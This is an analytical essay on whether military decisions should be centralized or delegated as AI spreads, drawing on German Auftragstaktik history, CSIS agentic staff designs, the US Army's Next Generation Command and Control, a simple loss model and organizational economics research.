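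The contract between superior and subordinate has to be negotiated, and it binds both, so a superior who keeps intervening breaks it, just as a subordinate who ignores the intent does. Slightly East of New's *Auftragstaktik in one simple diagram* lists what a superior should find out first: whether the subordinate understands how the mission fits the wider operation, has the skill to complete it, and has the character to change the mission without orders if the intent requires that. One of Boyd's slides, which Slightly East of New (2026) reproduces, borrows a similar idea from the German general Hermann Balck, that bonds of trust keep an organization internally simple, which lets it adapt quickly.

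It is hard to see how a commander could make such a contract with software. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) questions whether all the principles of mission command can apply to machines. An autonomous drone may follow a stated purpose, but it lacks the understanding of a particular commander's thinking that a human subordinate can develop over years of working together.

### Whether AI can do the interpreting

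AI could still undermine van Creveld's argument if it could interpret a battle, not just report on it. James Johnson's *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that it can't, based on Boyd's second step, orientation. Boyd thought that heredity, culture, past experience and unfolding events shape how people see a situation, which in turn shapes what they notice, decide and do. Johnson accepts that machine learning helps with standardized work such as image recognition, satellite navigation and logistics. But he expects its predictions to get worse when data are scarce, biased or planted by the enemy, and war constantly produces such conditions because the opponent reacts.

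In the example of the guns in the wood, a model may correctly recognize four howitzers. Judging whether they are preparing an attack or covering a retreat is a matter of orientation, and an enemy who knows how the model works will try to make one look like the other. Johnson concludes that the more armies rely on AI, the more they will need human judgment at every level, including from junior leaders with initiative and flexibility.

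Johnson's 2022 claim that machines cannot interpret holds up less well today than his warning about unfamiliar or manipulated data. Maven's language models can already help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, according to the system's former technology chief. People misread new situations too, as Johnson admits. His argument also supports human judgment without showing where that human should be, since a general at headquarters has experience and intuition as well. It favors leaders at the front only if interpretation depends on being there. That is plausible for judging the mood of a village or the morale of a tired platoon, but much less so for interpreting a missile launch 500 kilometers away.

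Boyd's theory is weak support for so strong a claim. Critics call the loop simplistic, unoriginal and impossible to test. Richard and colleagues also find it so broad that it can be read in several ways, which is partly why NATO developed its own model of the command cycle. Johnson replies that Boyd never intended a rigorously tested model, and that the loop is a useful analogy for how commanders and organizations adapt. If Johnson is right, the loop can help explain the argument but isn't evidence for it.

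Johnson also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose work complicates the case for delegation. In a complex system, nobody can foresee every failure, so the people on the spot need authority to respond. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others, so a central authority has to respond before that happens. Perrow dismissed delegation for systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and a theater-wide network of sensors, weapons and software could easily be one of them.

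The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) proposes that the US Air Force separate information from permission. Everyone would share data through a tightly coupled network, but authority to decide would stay loosely coupled except where the risk demands central control. This only partly answers Perrow, because two units with separate permissions can still interfere with each other if their actions affect the same network.

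### How much the Germans really delegated

The early weeks of the First World War showed both the strengths and the weaknesses of Auftragstaktik. In East Prussia, General von François ignored an order to defend Königsberg and attacked the Russians at the border. His army headquarters learned of the battle when his artillery asked for more ammunition. He won, and nobody punished him. In the west, Moltke's nephew, the younger Moltke, ran the campaign from too far behind the front and left three armies to coordinate among themselves. Their commanders knew too little about one another's situations to do so and missed a chance to destroy the French Fifth Army. On September 1 and 2, 1914, the supreme headquarters received no reports from two of the three armies. Sonnenberger contrasts this with 1870, when the elder Moltke restricted his army commanders once their movements had to be coordinated.

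Accounts conflict on the later stages of the First World War. Nelsen argues that new defensive and assault tactics from 1916 to 1918 required great initiative even from sergeants. A recent study that Stahel cites suggests that trench warfare reduced the practice of Auftragstaktik (mission command) from 1917 onward. Both could be right if sergeants gained freedom while the officers above them lost it.

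The larger dispute concerns the Second World War. Stahel cites Marco Sigg, who compared German theory and practice from 1869 to 1945 and studied three wartime divisions in detail. Sigg found little Auftragstaktik at the lower tactical levels. Radio and leading from the front let superiors supervise their subordinates closely, so independent action was reserved for unforeseen circumstances. A 1944 training document put adherence to orders at 95 percent and deviation at 5 percent. Senior commanders, however, insisted on their freedom even when what they wanted contradicted the intent of their orders. Sigg blames ambition, rivalry and a constant overestimate of what an attack could achieve.

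This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the German army as proof that captains should decide for themselves. But Sigg's three divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, where there was less room for bold maneuver than in France in 1940. The 5 percent figure is also less damaging than it looks, because Auftragstaktik allowed departures from orders only in exceptional cases, and an officer who chose his own method for an assigned task was following orders. Stahel rejects the idea of a golden age of Auftragstaktik, but he doesn't call it a fiction. He thinks the practice rose and fell with the situation, the level of command, the available radios and the personalities involved.

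### The danger of delegating too much

Lieutenant Colonel Trent Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, accepts that the German method was very effective but objects to how American officers have interpreted it. He writes that many of them want to push every decision as far down the chain of command as possible and believe the Germans did the same. They like to quote Moltke's remark that no plan survives with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, but Moltke also wrote that abandoning a well-made plan without pressing need was always a serious matter.

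Lythgoe's main example is the German crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940. Heinz Guderian's corps had planned and rehearsed the crossing before the campaign, and one of its divisions had a detailed schedule for coordinating its fire. On May 13 that division broke through in the center while the French stopped the divisions on either side. Its commander, Friedrich Kirchner, pressed on during the night without orders, as Guderian would have wanted, but this left his infantry in a narrow corridor without tanks. When the French prepared to counterattack the next morning, Guderian raced back to the river and hurried tanks across, and they reached the decisive ridge just before the French. Holding the ground that Kirchner's initiative had won required a superior who could see the danger and move the reserves.

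Lythgoe then compares two Israeli campaigns. In 1956 Israeli brigades fought almost independently, guided by little more than a mission and the commander's intent. They failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. The army then strengthened the coordinating role of its higher commanders, and in 1967 it won decisively. The wars also differed in other ways, including Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the first day of the 1967 war, so tighter coordination can't fully explain the victory. Control also varied between divisions in 1967. Israel Tal improvised his division's advance along the coast, while Ariel Sharon's division fought a tightly controlled set-piece attack.

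His most original point is that a commander's intent becomes less useful as a battle goes on. The intent rests on a guess about how the battle will unfold. As events depart from that guess, subordinates who share the intent start to draw different conclusions from it, and the force may lose coordination even if each of them acts sensibly. To prevent this, commanders have to refresh the common understanding from time to time.

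Detailed command has also won battles. Blaxland (2025), in *Mission Command and the Australian Army*, recalls that Sir John Monash, an engineer in civilian life, left nothing to chance in his orders for the Australian attack at Amiens on August 8, 1918, part of a larger Allied offensive that broke through the German front. Monash had time to prepare and a fixed line to attack. These conditions suit detailed orders, but they rarely last once the front begins to move.

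### Miller's challenge to mission command

In *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment* (2026), Charles Miller asks whether mission command makes armies more effective at all. He reviews other scholars' work and applies it to war along coasts, without gathering data or running tests of his own. His article can therefore expose weak assumptions in the case for delegation, but it can't show that centralized armies fight better.

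Miller starts with the most developed version of the case for delegating, by the political scientist Stephen Biddle. As weapons became deadlier during the nineteenth century, soldiers had to spread out to survive. Their superiors could no longer see them or shout orders to them, so the soldiers had to decide more for themselves. Miller points out that the argument depends on technology. If satellites and helmet cameras let a commander see the troops again, much of the reason for delegating disappears.

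Other scholars in his review ask why some armies refuse to delegate, and cite ethnic exclusion, strict social hierarchies or rulers' fear of coups. They mostly assume that delegation helps. An army whose rulers fear it may also have badly trained officers promoted for loyalty, so we can't tell from its defeats how much harm centralization did.

Miller relies on Stahel for the German case. He argues that if delegation does not explain the German army's skill, the general case for it is seriously weakened, because no other example has been as influential. Much of the argument here depends on Sigg's three divisions, which seem like limited evidence for it.

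Miller also borrows from research on organizations. The economists Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos describe a trade-off in which independent units adapt better to surprises but coordinate worse. Another group of researchers finds a trade-off between speed and quality, and concludes that organizations in a hurry should centralize. Nelsen believed the opposite, that delegation was faster. The researchers seem to have in mind the time a group loses comparing options, and Nelsen the time a subordinate loses waiting for permission. Either can be the main delay in battle.

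Miller expects coordination to matter most in coastal war because, as in the earlier radar example, several services must act together in the short gap that a cyberattack opens. He finds a similar need on land in Ukraine, where Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute describes attacks that follow a strict sequence. Drones survey a sector, then drones and artillery isolate it and wear down the defenders. Only then do tanks and infantry close in, because a commander who sends them too early loses the force. But Miller would keep mission command for jungle fighting, where trees hide troops from sensors, and for when the enemy jams or falsifies communications. He also doubts that any commander could absorb everything the sensors report. He advises training for both styles of command.

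None of the available defenses of mission command answers Miller directly, though several address the same doubts. An article in Small Wars Journal responds to the objection that Germany lost both world wars by arguing that Auftragstaktik is largely a tactical method and cannot guarantee strategic success. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* cites van Creveld's study of German fighting power as evidence of its superiority in the Second World War, and insists that headquarters should centralize only the intent unless it must centralize more.

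Other defenders blame American disappointments on poor imitation of the German method. According to an article in HistoryNet, the US military has paid lip service to the idea while its brigades issue orders as thick as a telephone directory. The historian Jörg Muth, quoted in another Small Wars Journal article, argues that Americans mistook a whole philosophy of command for a way of phrasing orders. If they are right, those disappointments are weak evidence against the method itself. But if defenders attribute every failure to incomplete adoption, no result could count against their view.

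Some direct evidence supports leaving decisions to leaders at the front, but it is thin. According to Nelsen, battalion commanders at the US Army's National Training Center in the 1980s who tried to control even part of their force in detail usually could not keep up with the enemy's attack. They had none of today's software. Robert Kewley later tested the German idea in a computer simulation in which local commanders followed mission goals and a few simple decision rules. Results improved, most of all for more capable future forces. But the simulated local commanders had a better picture of their surroundings and, being software, applied the rules without fatigue or fear.

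## The case for AI at every level and for shifting control

The arguments for headquarters and for the front both assume that only a large staff can plan a complex operation, so a leader in contact with the enemy has little more than local knowledge. Some writers think better networks and AI have made this assumption outdated. They want to give every level its own tools for analysis and planning, or to let authority move up and down as the situation changes, and several want both.

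### Power to the edge

Alberts and Hayes (2003), in *Power to the Edge*, drew a more radical conclusion from the theory of networked warfare that Alberts had helped to write. In most armies, the people at the edge have the least information and the least authority. Alberts and Hayes wanted to give them access to the network and remove the constraints that exist only because headquarters once lacked good information. One such constraint might be the rule that a battalion needs permission to fire into its neighbor's sector. If the battalions can see each other's positions, the rule may prevent more useful shots than accidents.

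Commanders would still keep the intent consistent across the force, move resources as needs changed, and write rules of engagement for units to apply on their own. The middle layers, which mostly pass information up and orders down, would shrink.

John Stenbit, the Pentagon official who asked for the book, explains in the foreword how information would reach the edge. With a telephone, the person who has the information must know who needs it and how to reach them, and must catch them at the right moment. A broadcaster doesn't have to know every recipient, and email doesn't require both sides to be present at once. On a network, owners post the information they have and users look for what they need, which Stenbit calls "smart pull". The shelled company in the earlier example could then find the radar track of the guns in the wood without waiting for a division analyst to think of sending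 it.

Alberts and Hayes write that units can coordinate themselves only if they understand the intent in the same way, share a good picture of the situation, are competent at every level, and trust one another and their equipment. Their historical model is Nelson's fleet at Trafalgar in 1805, but few armies can count on subordinates as experienced as Nelson's captains. Stenbit expected technology to end the bandwidth shortage within a decade, but an enemy can bring it back by jamming. A unit that depends on the network for its power loses much of that power when the connection fails, so later proposals also put more of the computing at the edge.

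### Small command posts that plan like large ones

The war in Ukraine added a more urgent reason to shrink headquarters. Alexander Kott told Breaking Defense that American command posts still look like a bunch of vehicles, antennas and tents, and that they would survive for "minutes" on the Ukrainian front. Sidharth Kaushal similarly noted that Western systems process information at a few central hubs, which an enemy can study and attack. He expects better processing to move key decisions toward the edges of the network, including to small forward posts that use AI instead of a large staff.

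Some of the equipment already exists. Dave Sterling, whose company Royce GEO sells image analysis, said one person with a laptop, a heavy battery and a satellite terminal in a backpack can run object-recognition software from a pickup truck. The antenna alone used to weigh 160 pounds and take three men to carry. Kott also wants AI to manage the communication links. It could route messages around a jammed relay or hold back surveillance video so that a few lines of target coordinates get through.

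Good software doesn't give a small command post authority over other units' weapons. A captain might use it to draft an excellent plan that relies on the division's rockets and a ship's missiles, but someone with authority over both has to release them. Missiles also remain scarce, even when software removes the shortage of planners.

The most detailed designs for smaller staffs come from Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 report from the think tank CSIS. They argue that Napoleon would still recognize the modern staff, with its separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations and so on, and that it has become too slow and too easy to hit. They offer three replacements:

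- The Networked Staff keeps the sections but gives each one an AI agent and far fewer people. The intelligence agent predicts what the enemy might do, and the agent for artillery and missiles turns this into possible targets and checks them against the ammunition in stock. People review the results. If a link between two agents breaks, the work stops there.
- The Relational Staff gives the commander several competing teams of agents, each of which can run a whole planning cycle in seconds. One team might plan to wear the enemy down from defensive positions while another plans to strike first. This design needs the fewest people, and it depends heavily on a commander who knows what to ask.
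- The Adaptive Staff treats planning as a loop that never ends. A small human staff steers a planning agent, while other agents check the plan against supplies, readiness and enemy movements and send back corrections. Constant revision could also pull units in different directions or bury the staff in options.

Jensen and Strohmeyer asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to rate the designs against a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. The Adaptive Staff scored highest, averaging 4.39, compared with 3.90 for the Relational Staff and 3.59 for the Networked Staff, and the difference was statistically significant. These scores are good evidence that the models rate the Adaptive Staff higher, but much weaker evidence that officers would plan better with it. Officers helped to develop and criticize the options in three workshops, but the scores don't come from real staffs fighting a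 simulated war.

Even the models' outputs differed in places, with Claude's strongly favoring the Relational Staff for the landing. Jensen's later summary, American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, nevertheless reports that the Adaptive Staff beat the alternatives in each case. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at the AI company Scale AI, so both had an interest in the results. The report's main recommendation, several years of wargames in which competing staff designs face the same threats, seems sound whichever design did best.

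### Condensing reports and distilling guidance

Even if every level has capable tools, someone still has to decide what information each one receives. In *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article published by the US Army War College, Matei and Reed (2025) argue for a deliberately unequal flow, in which abundant data travels up from the field and short guidance travels back down. They draw on research that found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse.

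Their proposal has two stages. "Condensation" turns raw video, reports and signals into structured records. One kind of database stores the links between people, places and supplies, so an analyst could trace which depot feeds an enemy battery. Another stores text and images by meaning, so a search for damaged bridges could also find a report that only mentions a collapsed span. "Distillation" then selects the information relevant to the commander's decisions. Instead of forty updates about bridges, a battalion commander might get one message saying that the main supply route is out and recommending another within four hours.

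Matei and Reed borrow a method from Gilles Desclaux, a retired French general, and two colleagues. The commander first names the three to five questions that matter most. Simple rules raise alerts for straightforward questions, such as whether a bridge is damaged. People and software work together on harder ones, such as whether the enemy is changing its posture. Alerts go to one screen, where the staff can check the evidence and adjust the thresholds.

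The article also suggests ways to measure whether this works: how much data arrives per minute, how long it takes to make the data usable, how long the whole cycle from detection to action takes, and how far users trust the output. Its main number comes from a simulation by West Point engineering students, in which AI aids cut the time from sensor to shooter from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. That is a useful saving, but it doesn't tell us whether the decisions were any good. The measure of trust worries me less for what it includes than for what it could reward

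: a count of how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations would rise just as much if they stopped checking them.

The proposal also differs from *Power to the Edge* on who chooses the information. Alberts and Hayes wanted people at the edge to search the network for whatever they thought they needed. Under the War College proposal, software chooses for them, and tactical teams see only what helps them act quickly within the commander's intent. If a higher headquarters sets the filter, it has already made part of the company commander's decision. Matei and Reed let commanders question the system, but commanders can't ask about a report if they don't know it exists.

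### How Next Generation Command and Control is built

The US Army's new command system could support most of these ideas. Called Next Generation Command and Control, it replaces a collection of separate systems, between which staffs had to move data by hand, with interchangeable applications that draw on shared data. It has four main parts:

- Network links, including private 5G, carry the data.
- Computers in the cloud and smaller ones with the units store and process it.
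- A common data layer makes the same data available to different programs.
- Applications do particular jobs, such as planning artillery fire or recognizing targets.

The Army chose a baseline for the data layer in June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). The defense company Anduril leads the work. Its Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry provide what the Army calls an "edge-to-cloud data mesh". A third company, Raft, supplies registries, federation, and tools that convert data from one format to another.

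In this kind of mesh, data can stay in many places rather than one central store. A registry records what data exists and where to find it, and federation lets a user search several stores as if they were one. In the example of the wood, the radar track could sit on the division's own computer. The artillery program, the company commander's tablet and an analyst in another country could find it through the registry, as long as their links worked.

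The split between local machines and the cloud depends mostly on what a unit can carry and power. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) quotes Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects for command and control. He said that AI at the strategic level has almost no limits on storage and computing, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story." This favors keeping large models and long archives in the cloud, and the current map, orders and smaller models with the unit. The Army also wants soldiers and developers to be able to adjust models at the edge, because a model that works in one place may do badly in another.

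The information available at each level is still changing. In a January 2026 exercise, a platoon leader and a staff sergeant in the 4th Infantry Division used Android devices to share reports while screening from concealed positions. At division level, AI models search sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander decides whether to fire. But Heininger reports that in December 2025 the Army was still working out which AI tools each level needs, from corps to company and below.

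The divisions also have different lead suppliers, Anduril for the 4th and Lockheed Martin for the 25th, so the common data layer has to keep two tailored systems compatible. In May 2026 the 25th linked sensors, weapons and airspace control across Hawaii, the Philippines and the continental United States, and the 4th tested its version at full scale under cyber and electronic attack.

None of this determines who makes the decisions, because the same data layer that lets a captain find the division's radar track also lets a general monitor the captain's decisions. CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education* suggests that every level from squad to theater army consult one continuously refined model. All of them would then get much the same advice.

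### When a decision should move up or down

Other writers care less about where the tools are than about when authority should move. Alberts and Hayes reviewed how successful twentieth-century forces were commanded from the theater level and found no single best method. They sort the methods from most to least centralized:

| Method | What the theater headquarters sends down | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
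| Cyclic | Detailed orders on a fixed schedule | Soviet forces in the Second World War; the US Air Force's 72-hour air tasking cycle in 2003 |
| Interventionist | Detailed orders that it can change at any time | Soviet forces in the Cold War, which rehearsed standard operations like football plays |
| Problem-solving | Objectives, with milestones, boundaries and limits on resources | US Army and Navy |
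| Problem-bounding | Objectives with few other constraints | British officers in NATO, whose orders were about a third as long as American ones |
| Selective control | General missions; it steps in only for major threats or opportunities | Modern Israeli forces |
| Control-free | Missions, then support and resources | German corps commanders early in the Second World War |

They argue that the right choice depends on how mobile the fighting is, how continuous communications are, how much good information moves between levels, how competent the officers and troops are, and how much initiative superiors can expect of them. Detailed orders suit static fronts, poor communications and inexperienced officers. Skilled subordinates in a fast-moving war can work from orders with much less detail.

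Most of these conditions change over months or years, so they are more useful for organizing an army than for making decisions in the moment. Brown (2005), in *Power to the Edge…Sometimes*, looks for a rule that could work during a fight. Brown, then an Air Force captain at a research laboratory, starts with Robert Leonhard's proposal that whoever has the more accurate and timely information should decide, whether that is the subordinate or headquarters. Richard Chilcoat had noticed a problem with using networks to justify delegation. Once everyone sees the same map, the local commander no longer knows more than headquarters, so the network supports centralization just as well.

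Brown replies that seeing a situation isn't the same as understanding it. He gives the example of sorting newly hatched chicks by sex, which a few people can do but can't explain to everyone else. Authority should therefore go to whoever understands the situation best. But even this person may favor the wrong course when supplies are short. As the Allies advanced across France, Patton and Montgomery competed for supplies, each pressing for his own approach. Under Brown's final rule, the decision goes to someone who both understands the situation and is committed to the best result for the whole force.

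This would let the company commander decide whether to strike the guns in the wood with the company's own drones. The decision would move to headquarters if the strike needed one of the division's last long-range missiles, or if satellite images showed that the guns were part of a much larger attack. It would return to the company commander if the larger threat passed, or if the company noticed something that headquarters couldn't interpret.

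The rule is appealing, but someone has to decide who understands most at a given moment. Brown admits that there is no clear way to know this, and he doesn't say who would decide. Under selective control, the decision falls to the senior commander, who must hold back most of the time and then step in firmly, while subordinates must accept the change at once. Moltke did something similar in 1870 when he tightened control over two of his armies and left the third free. This can work, but the senior commander still controls where authority lies and may be badly placed to judge whether a captain understands the local situation better.

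Changing the arrangement in the middle of a battle causes further problems. The news has to reach everyone affected, including units with poor communications, or two people may give conflicting orders while each thinks they are in charge. A general who takes over has to catch up on details that the subordinate has followed for hours, and the subordinate may already have committed the reserves. Jensen and Strohmeyer see the same danger in their Adaptive Staff, which could rearrange command relationships during a missile attack. They want explicit thresholds for decisions so that constant adjustment doesn't end in confusion.

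Commanders can avoid some of these problems by agreeing beforehand on triggers that shift control automatically, though these work best for situations that somebody foresaw. A division might let its brigades fire rockets freely until only twenty remain, then take back control. It might also let a brigade act alone once its link has been dead for fifteen minutes. But if a report arrives late, the division may count nineteen rockets while the brigade counts twenty-three. And if the link fails just as the rockets run low, one rule gives control to the division and the other gives it to the brigade.

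### Giving intent to a machine

Machines can follow triggers of this kind too, and *Meaningful Human Command* bases its argument on one. The paper, by four researchers in Australia, argues that a commander should be able to give an autonomous vehicle a purpose and limits, as commanders do with people under mission command, instead of supervising its every move. Constant supervision needs a constant link, which an enemy can attack, and sacrifices much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive.

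A fictional example shows how this might work. A soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defenses rule out a helicopter. The commander tells a driverless vehicle to take the casualty to a field hospital. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks the partly hidden one, putting concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report if its exposure rises above the limit or if a change of route adds more than 5 percent to the journey. When it raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour. The vehicle asks for approval, but the message fails. It takes the detour anyway, because the intent was to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. The commander approves the detour afterward.

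From this story the paper revises an assessment that Robert Bunker made in 2020 of which principles of mission command can apply to machines:

| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Revised view | Reason for the revised view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual trust | No | No | A commander can gain confidence in a machine, but it cannot trust the commander back |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense | It can work from a model of the mission and its limits |
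| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent can supply its goals and constraints |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders can state the result and leave the method open |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | It can solve local problems inside set limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can estimate risks and compare options |

Bunker also thought machines could meet the principle of competence, which the new comparison leaves out.

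The "no" for mutual trust is easier to accept than some of the other answers. A story in which the machine understands its orders cannot show that real machines would. According to the paper, research on shared understanding measures only the human side, and the machine's side has not yet been defined. Risk acceptance also looks doubtful, because a vehicle can calculate the odds of an ambush, but the commander and the wounded soldier bear the risk. The story also leaves out the hardest case, in which the vehicle would have to decide whether to fire a weapon.

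Even if the machine does all this well, the commander has moved a decision to the edge without leaving a person there to make it. The army becomes more decentralized on paper but loses the local human judgment that was the point of decentralizing. Jensen and Strohmeyer, who are otherwise enthusiastic about AI staffs, conclude that human discretion at the tactical edge could be irreplaceable early in a blockade, when the rules are unclear and a local mistake could start a wider war. They cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban missile crisis.

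*Meaningful Human Command* argues in reply that people choose the purpose, set the limits, certify the machine and answer for the result, so their judgment shapes what the machine does even when they are out of contact. A human subordinate also acts within limits that someone else set. The machine could even divide its task among other machines, all governed by the same human intent.

This addresses the worry about responsibility better than the worry about judgment. The intent contains what the commander knew when giving the order. A good subordinate can also recognize when the order no longer makes sense, which is why the German test is whether the superior would still have given the mission. If the enemy had captured the field hospital while the link was down, a human driver would have turned around. A capable AI model might well do the same today, but it is hard for the commander to know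 beforehand how the model will interpret a situation that nobody described to it.

German officers learned to predict one another through years of shared exercises. The paper calls for realistic training with machines so that commanders similarly learn what a particular system can and cannot do. A software update could change the system's behavior, and commanders would have to repeat some of their training.

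## What the disagreement turns on

Supporters of all three positions could agree that a headquarters sees more of the battle and that a unit at the front sees its own part sooner. They disagree about how much each advantage is worth and how quickly it fades. A small model can show which facts matter to this disagreement, but because its numbers are invented, it can't show which position is right.

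### One decision, two places to make it

Suppose a company has to keep deciding where along a road to hold its reserve, and the best spot shifts as the enemy moves. The loss from each choice is defined as the square of the distance, in hundreds of meters, between the chosen spot and the best one, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

Two quantities describe the battle. The variance V measures how much the best spot's position varies. Here V is 100, so the best spot is typically about a kilometer from its average position. The memory T measures how long information stays useful. T is 60 minutes, so the correlation between the best spot now and the best spot an hour ago is about 0.37.

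Headquarters fuses many sensors into a good picture with a small error, N = 5. But its data are d minutes old when the company acts on the order, so its loss is

N + 2V(1 − e^(−d/T)).

The second term is the average squared distance that the best spot has moved in the meantime. It is zero for fresh data and approaches 2V as the data become worthless.

The company uses fresh data but loses a total of 35: M = 20 because it sees less, and K = 15 because its choice fits badly with what its neighbors are doing.

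Suppose headquarters needs 19 minutes, the typical human planning time in a US Air Force experiment that Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Its loss is about 59, so the company should decide. If software cuts the delay to one minute, headquarters' loss drops to about 8 and its typical miss shrinks from about 770 meters to 290, so headquarters should decide. The shorter delay alone changes who should decide, because the company's competence is the same in both cases.

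The break-even delay is just under ten minutes, or about a sixth of T, so T matters as much as the delay. If T, the memory of the best spot, is only five minutes, headquarters loses 41 even with a one-minute delay, and the company should decide. If T is ten hours, a human staff taking 19 minutes loses only 11. Monash's detailed orders at Amiens suited a front that had barely moved for some time, whereas a fight between drones over one trench may have a very short memory. An army could sensibly centralize the first kind of decision and delegate the second on the same day.

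The formula slightly overstates the losses of a slow headquarters because it assumes that the staff treats old data as current. A staff that allowed for the data's age would shift its choice toward the average position. With a 19-minute delay, it would then lose about 50 instead of 59, still more than the company's 35.

### What happens when the order doesn't arrive

In the example so far, every order reaches the company. Let p be the probability that the link works when the company needs it, and let F be the loss when it fails. If headquarters decides with a one-minute delay, the average loss is 8.3p + F(1 − p). This is less than U, the loss when the company decides for itself, only if p is greater than (F − U)/(F − 8.3).

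| Company's own loss (U) | What the company does when the link fails | Loss on failure (F) | Headquarters does better if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | Keeps following an outdated plan | 100 | 0.71 |
| 35 | Improvises, but not well | 60 | 0.48 |
| 35 | Takes over the decision fully | 35 | 0 |
| 14, with local AI | Keeps following an outdated plan | 100 | 0.94 |
| 14, with local AI | Takes over fully, using its AI | 14 | 0 |

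An F of 100 is not extreme. In this model it is roughly the cost of following a plan that is 39 minutes old.

The third row corresponds to the proposal to shift control as conditions change, so that headquarters decides while the link works and the company decides when it doesn't. If the link works 70 percent of the time, this arrangement loses about 16 on average. Leaving every decision to the company loses 35, and centralizing without a fallback loses about 36. Most of the gain therefore comes from combining a fast headquarters with a company that can manage without it.

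Local AI can change the comparison even if headquarters performs as well as before. If it cuts the company's loss from 35 to 14 by giving it a better picture and showing it what its neighbors intend, a headquarters without a fallback needs a link that works more than 94 percent of the time to do better. But the company could also use the tool after the link fails. Headquarters then wins again at any p above zero, though by less than 6 points even with a perfect link. A modest error in any of the invented numbers would erase that lead.

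The zeros in the last column also depend on the generous assumption that a company commander who usually receives orders decides as well in an emergency as one who makes decisions every day.

### Does coordination require a center?

The model's 15-point penalty for poor coordination under delegation is an assumption. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that, at least for companies, the case for central control doesn't necessarily get stronger as units depend more on one another, though supporters of headquarters often argue that it does.

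They model a firm with two divisions. Each division's manager knows its local conditions and wants to suit decisions to them, but both divisions also lose money if their decisions are far apart. Each manager cares more about their own division's profits. The managers can either report to a neutral headquarters that makes both decisions, or talk to each other and decide separately. Nobody can verify what a manager says, and sending a message costs nothing.

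Managers in this setting exaggerate both to headquarters and to each other. Under central control, each expects headquarters to impose a compromise and overstates the local case to pull the compromise closer. This exaggeration gets worse as coordination becomes more important, because headquarters pays less attention to local conditions. The managers have less reason to exaggerate to each other when a mismatch would be very harmful, because each is then more willing to adjust to the other. Managers always tell headquarters at least as much as they tell each other, but this difference shrinks toward zero as coordination becomes more important.

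Centralization therefore does better only when coordination matters a lot and managers strongly favor their own divisions. If managers give their own division less than about 61 percent of the weight and the other division the rest, decentralization does better no matter how much coordination matters. Alonso and colleagues cite General Motors, which once paid managers a share of their own division's profits regardless of how the company did. It later made delegation work by setting up committees where the divisions exchanged information and by tying bonuses partly to the whole company's results.

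Military commanders have similar biases. A brigade commander who wants the division's last missiles has an incentive to describe the local threat as the worst one, much as Patton and Montgomery each pressed for supplies in France. The result suggests that the German army's shared training also mattered because officers who care about the whole force can coordinate without a superior deciding for them.

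War differs from the model in two ways that weaken the parallel. Units often act one after another, and when one manager in the model moves first, centralized decisions work better at any level of bias once coordination matters enough. The first mover can do what suits it and leave the other to adjust, as Steinmetz did in 1870 when he blocked the Second Army's roads. More importantly for AI, a military headquarters with its own drones and satellites can check whether a brigade is exaggerating, while headquarters in the model knows only what the managers report.

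In *Coordination and Organization Design*, Dessein, Lo and Minami (2021) assume that headquarters has some information of its own, but that the local manager's is better. In their theory, a more volatile environment favors delegation when units need little coordination, and centralization when they need a lot. They tested this on 189 department managers in twelve large stores around Tokyo, comparing how unpredictable each department's demand was with how many of fifteen possible tasks its manager handled, and the results fit the theory. According to the American Economic Association, where the need for coordination was high, going from low to high uncertainty about demand reduced delegation by roughly 10 percent. Store managers delegated more to department managers who were more experienced than they were, as one would expect if less experienced store managers found local surprises harder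 to judge.

This exposes a weakness in the model of the company and its reserve, where a larger V raises only headquarters' loss. Doubling V to 200 raises that loss from about 8 to 12 at a one-minute delay. But in a more volatile battle the neighbors are also reacting to surprises, so the company will find it harder to coordinate with them. If K doubles too, the company's loss rises from 35 to 50, and headquarters' lead grows. The popular argument that chaos always favors the leader on the spot is therefore too simple. It works best for units that can fight separately, and van Creveld's advice to organize for less dependence on information is partly a way to create such units.

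The store data show how one retailer assigned tasks, not whether different assignments would have worked better. And no competitor was jamming the telephones.

### Information tools and communication tools

*The distinct effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on firm organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013), an economics paper, opens with two examples of technology changing who has authority. A century ago, an ambassador could decide on war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Ambassadors lost most of that power when communication became faster. Computers, meanwhile, let nurses diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor.

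In their theory, a hierarchy reduces how much its members need to know. Junior people learn to handle common problems and pass unusual ones to their superiors. Juniors can solve more problems themselves when information becomes easier to obtain, but when communication becomes easier, they can ask for help more often and end up deciding less.

Bloom and colleagues tested this on about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and how far they controlled hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers combined the answers into one measure of autonomy and matched it with records of each firm's technology:

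- Enterprise resource planning, software that brings data on production, stocks, orders and finance into one system, went with 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy for plant managers.
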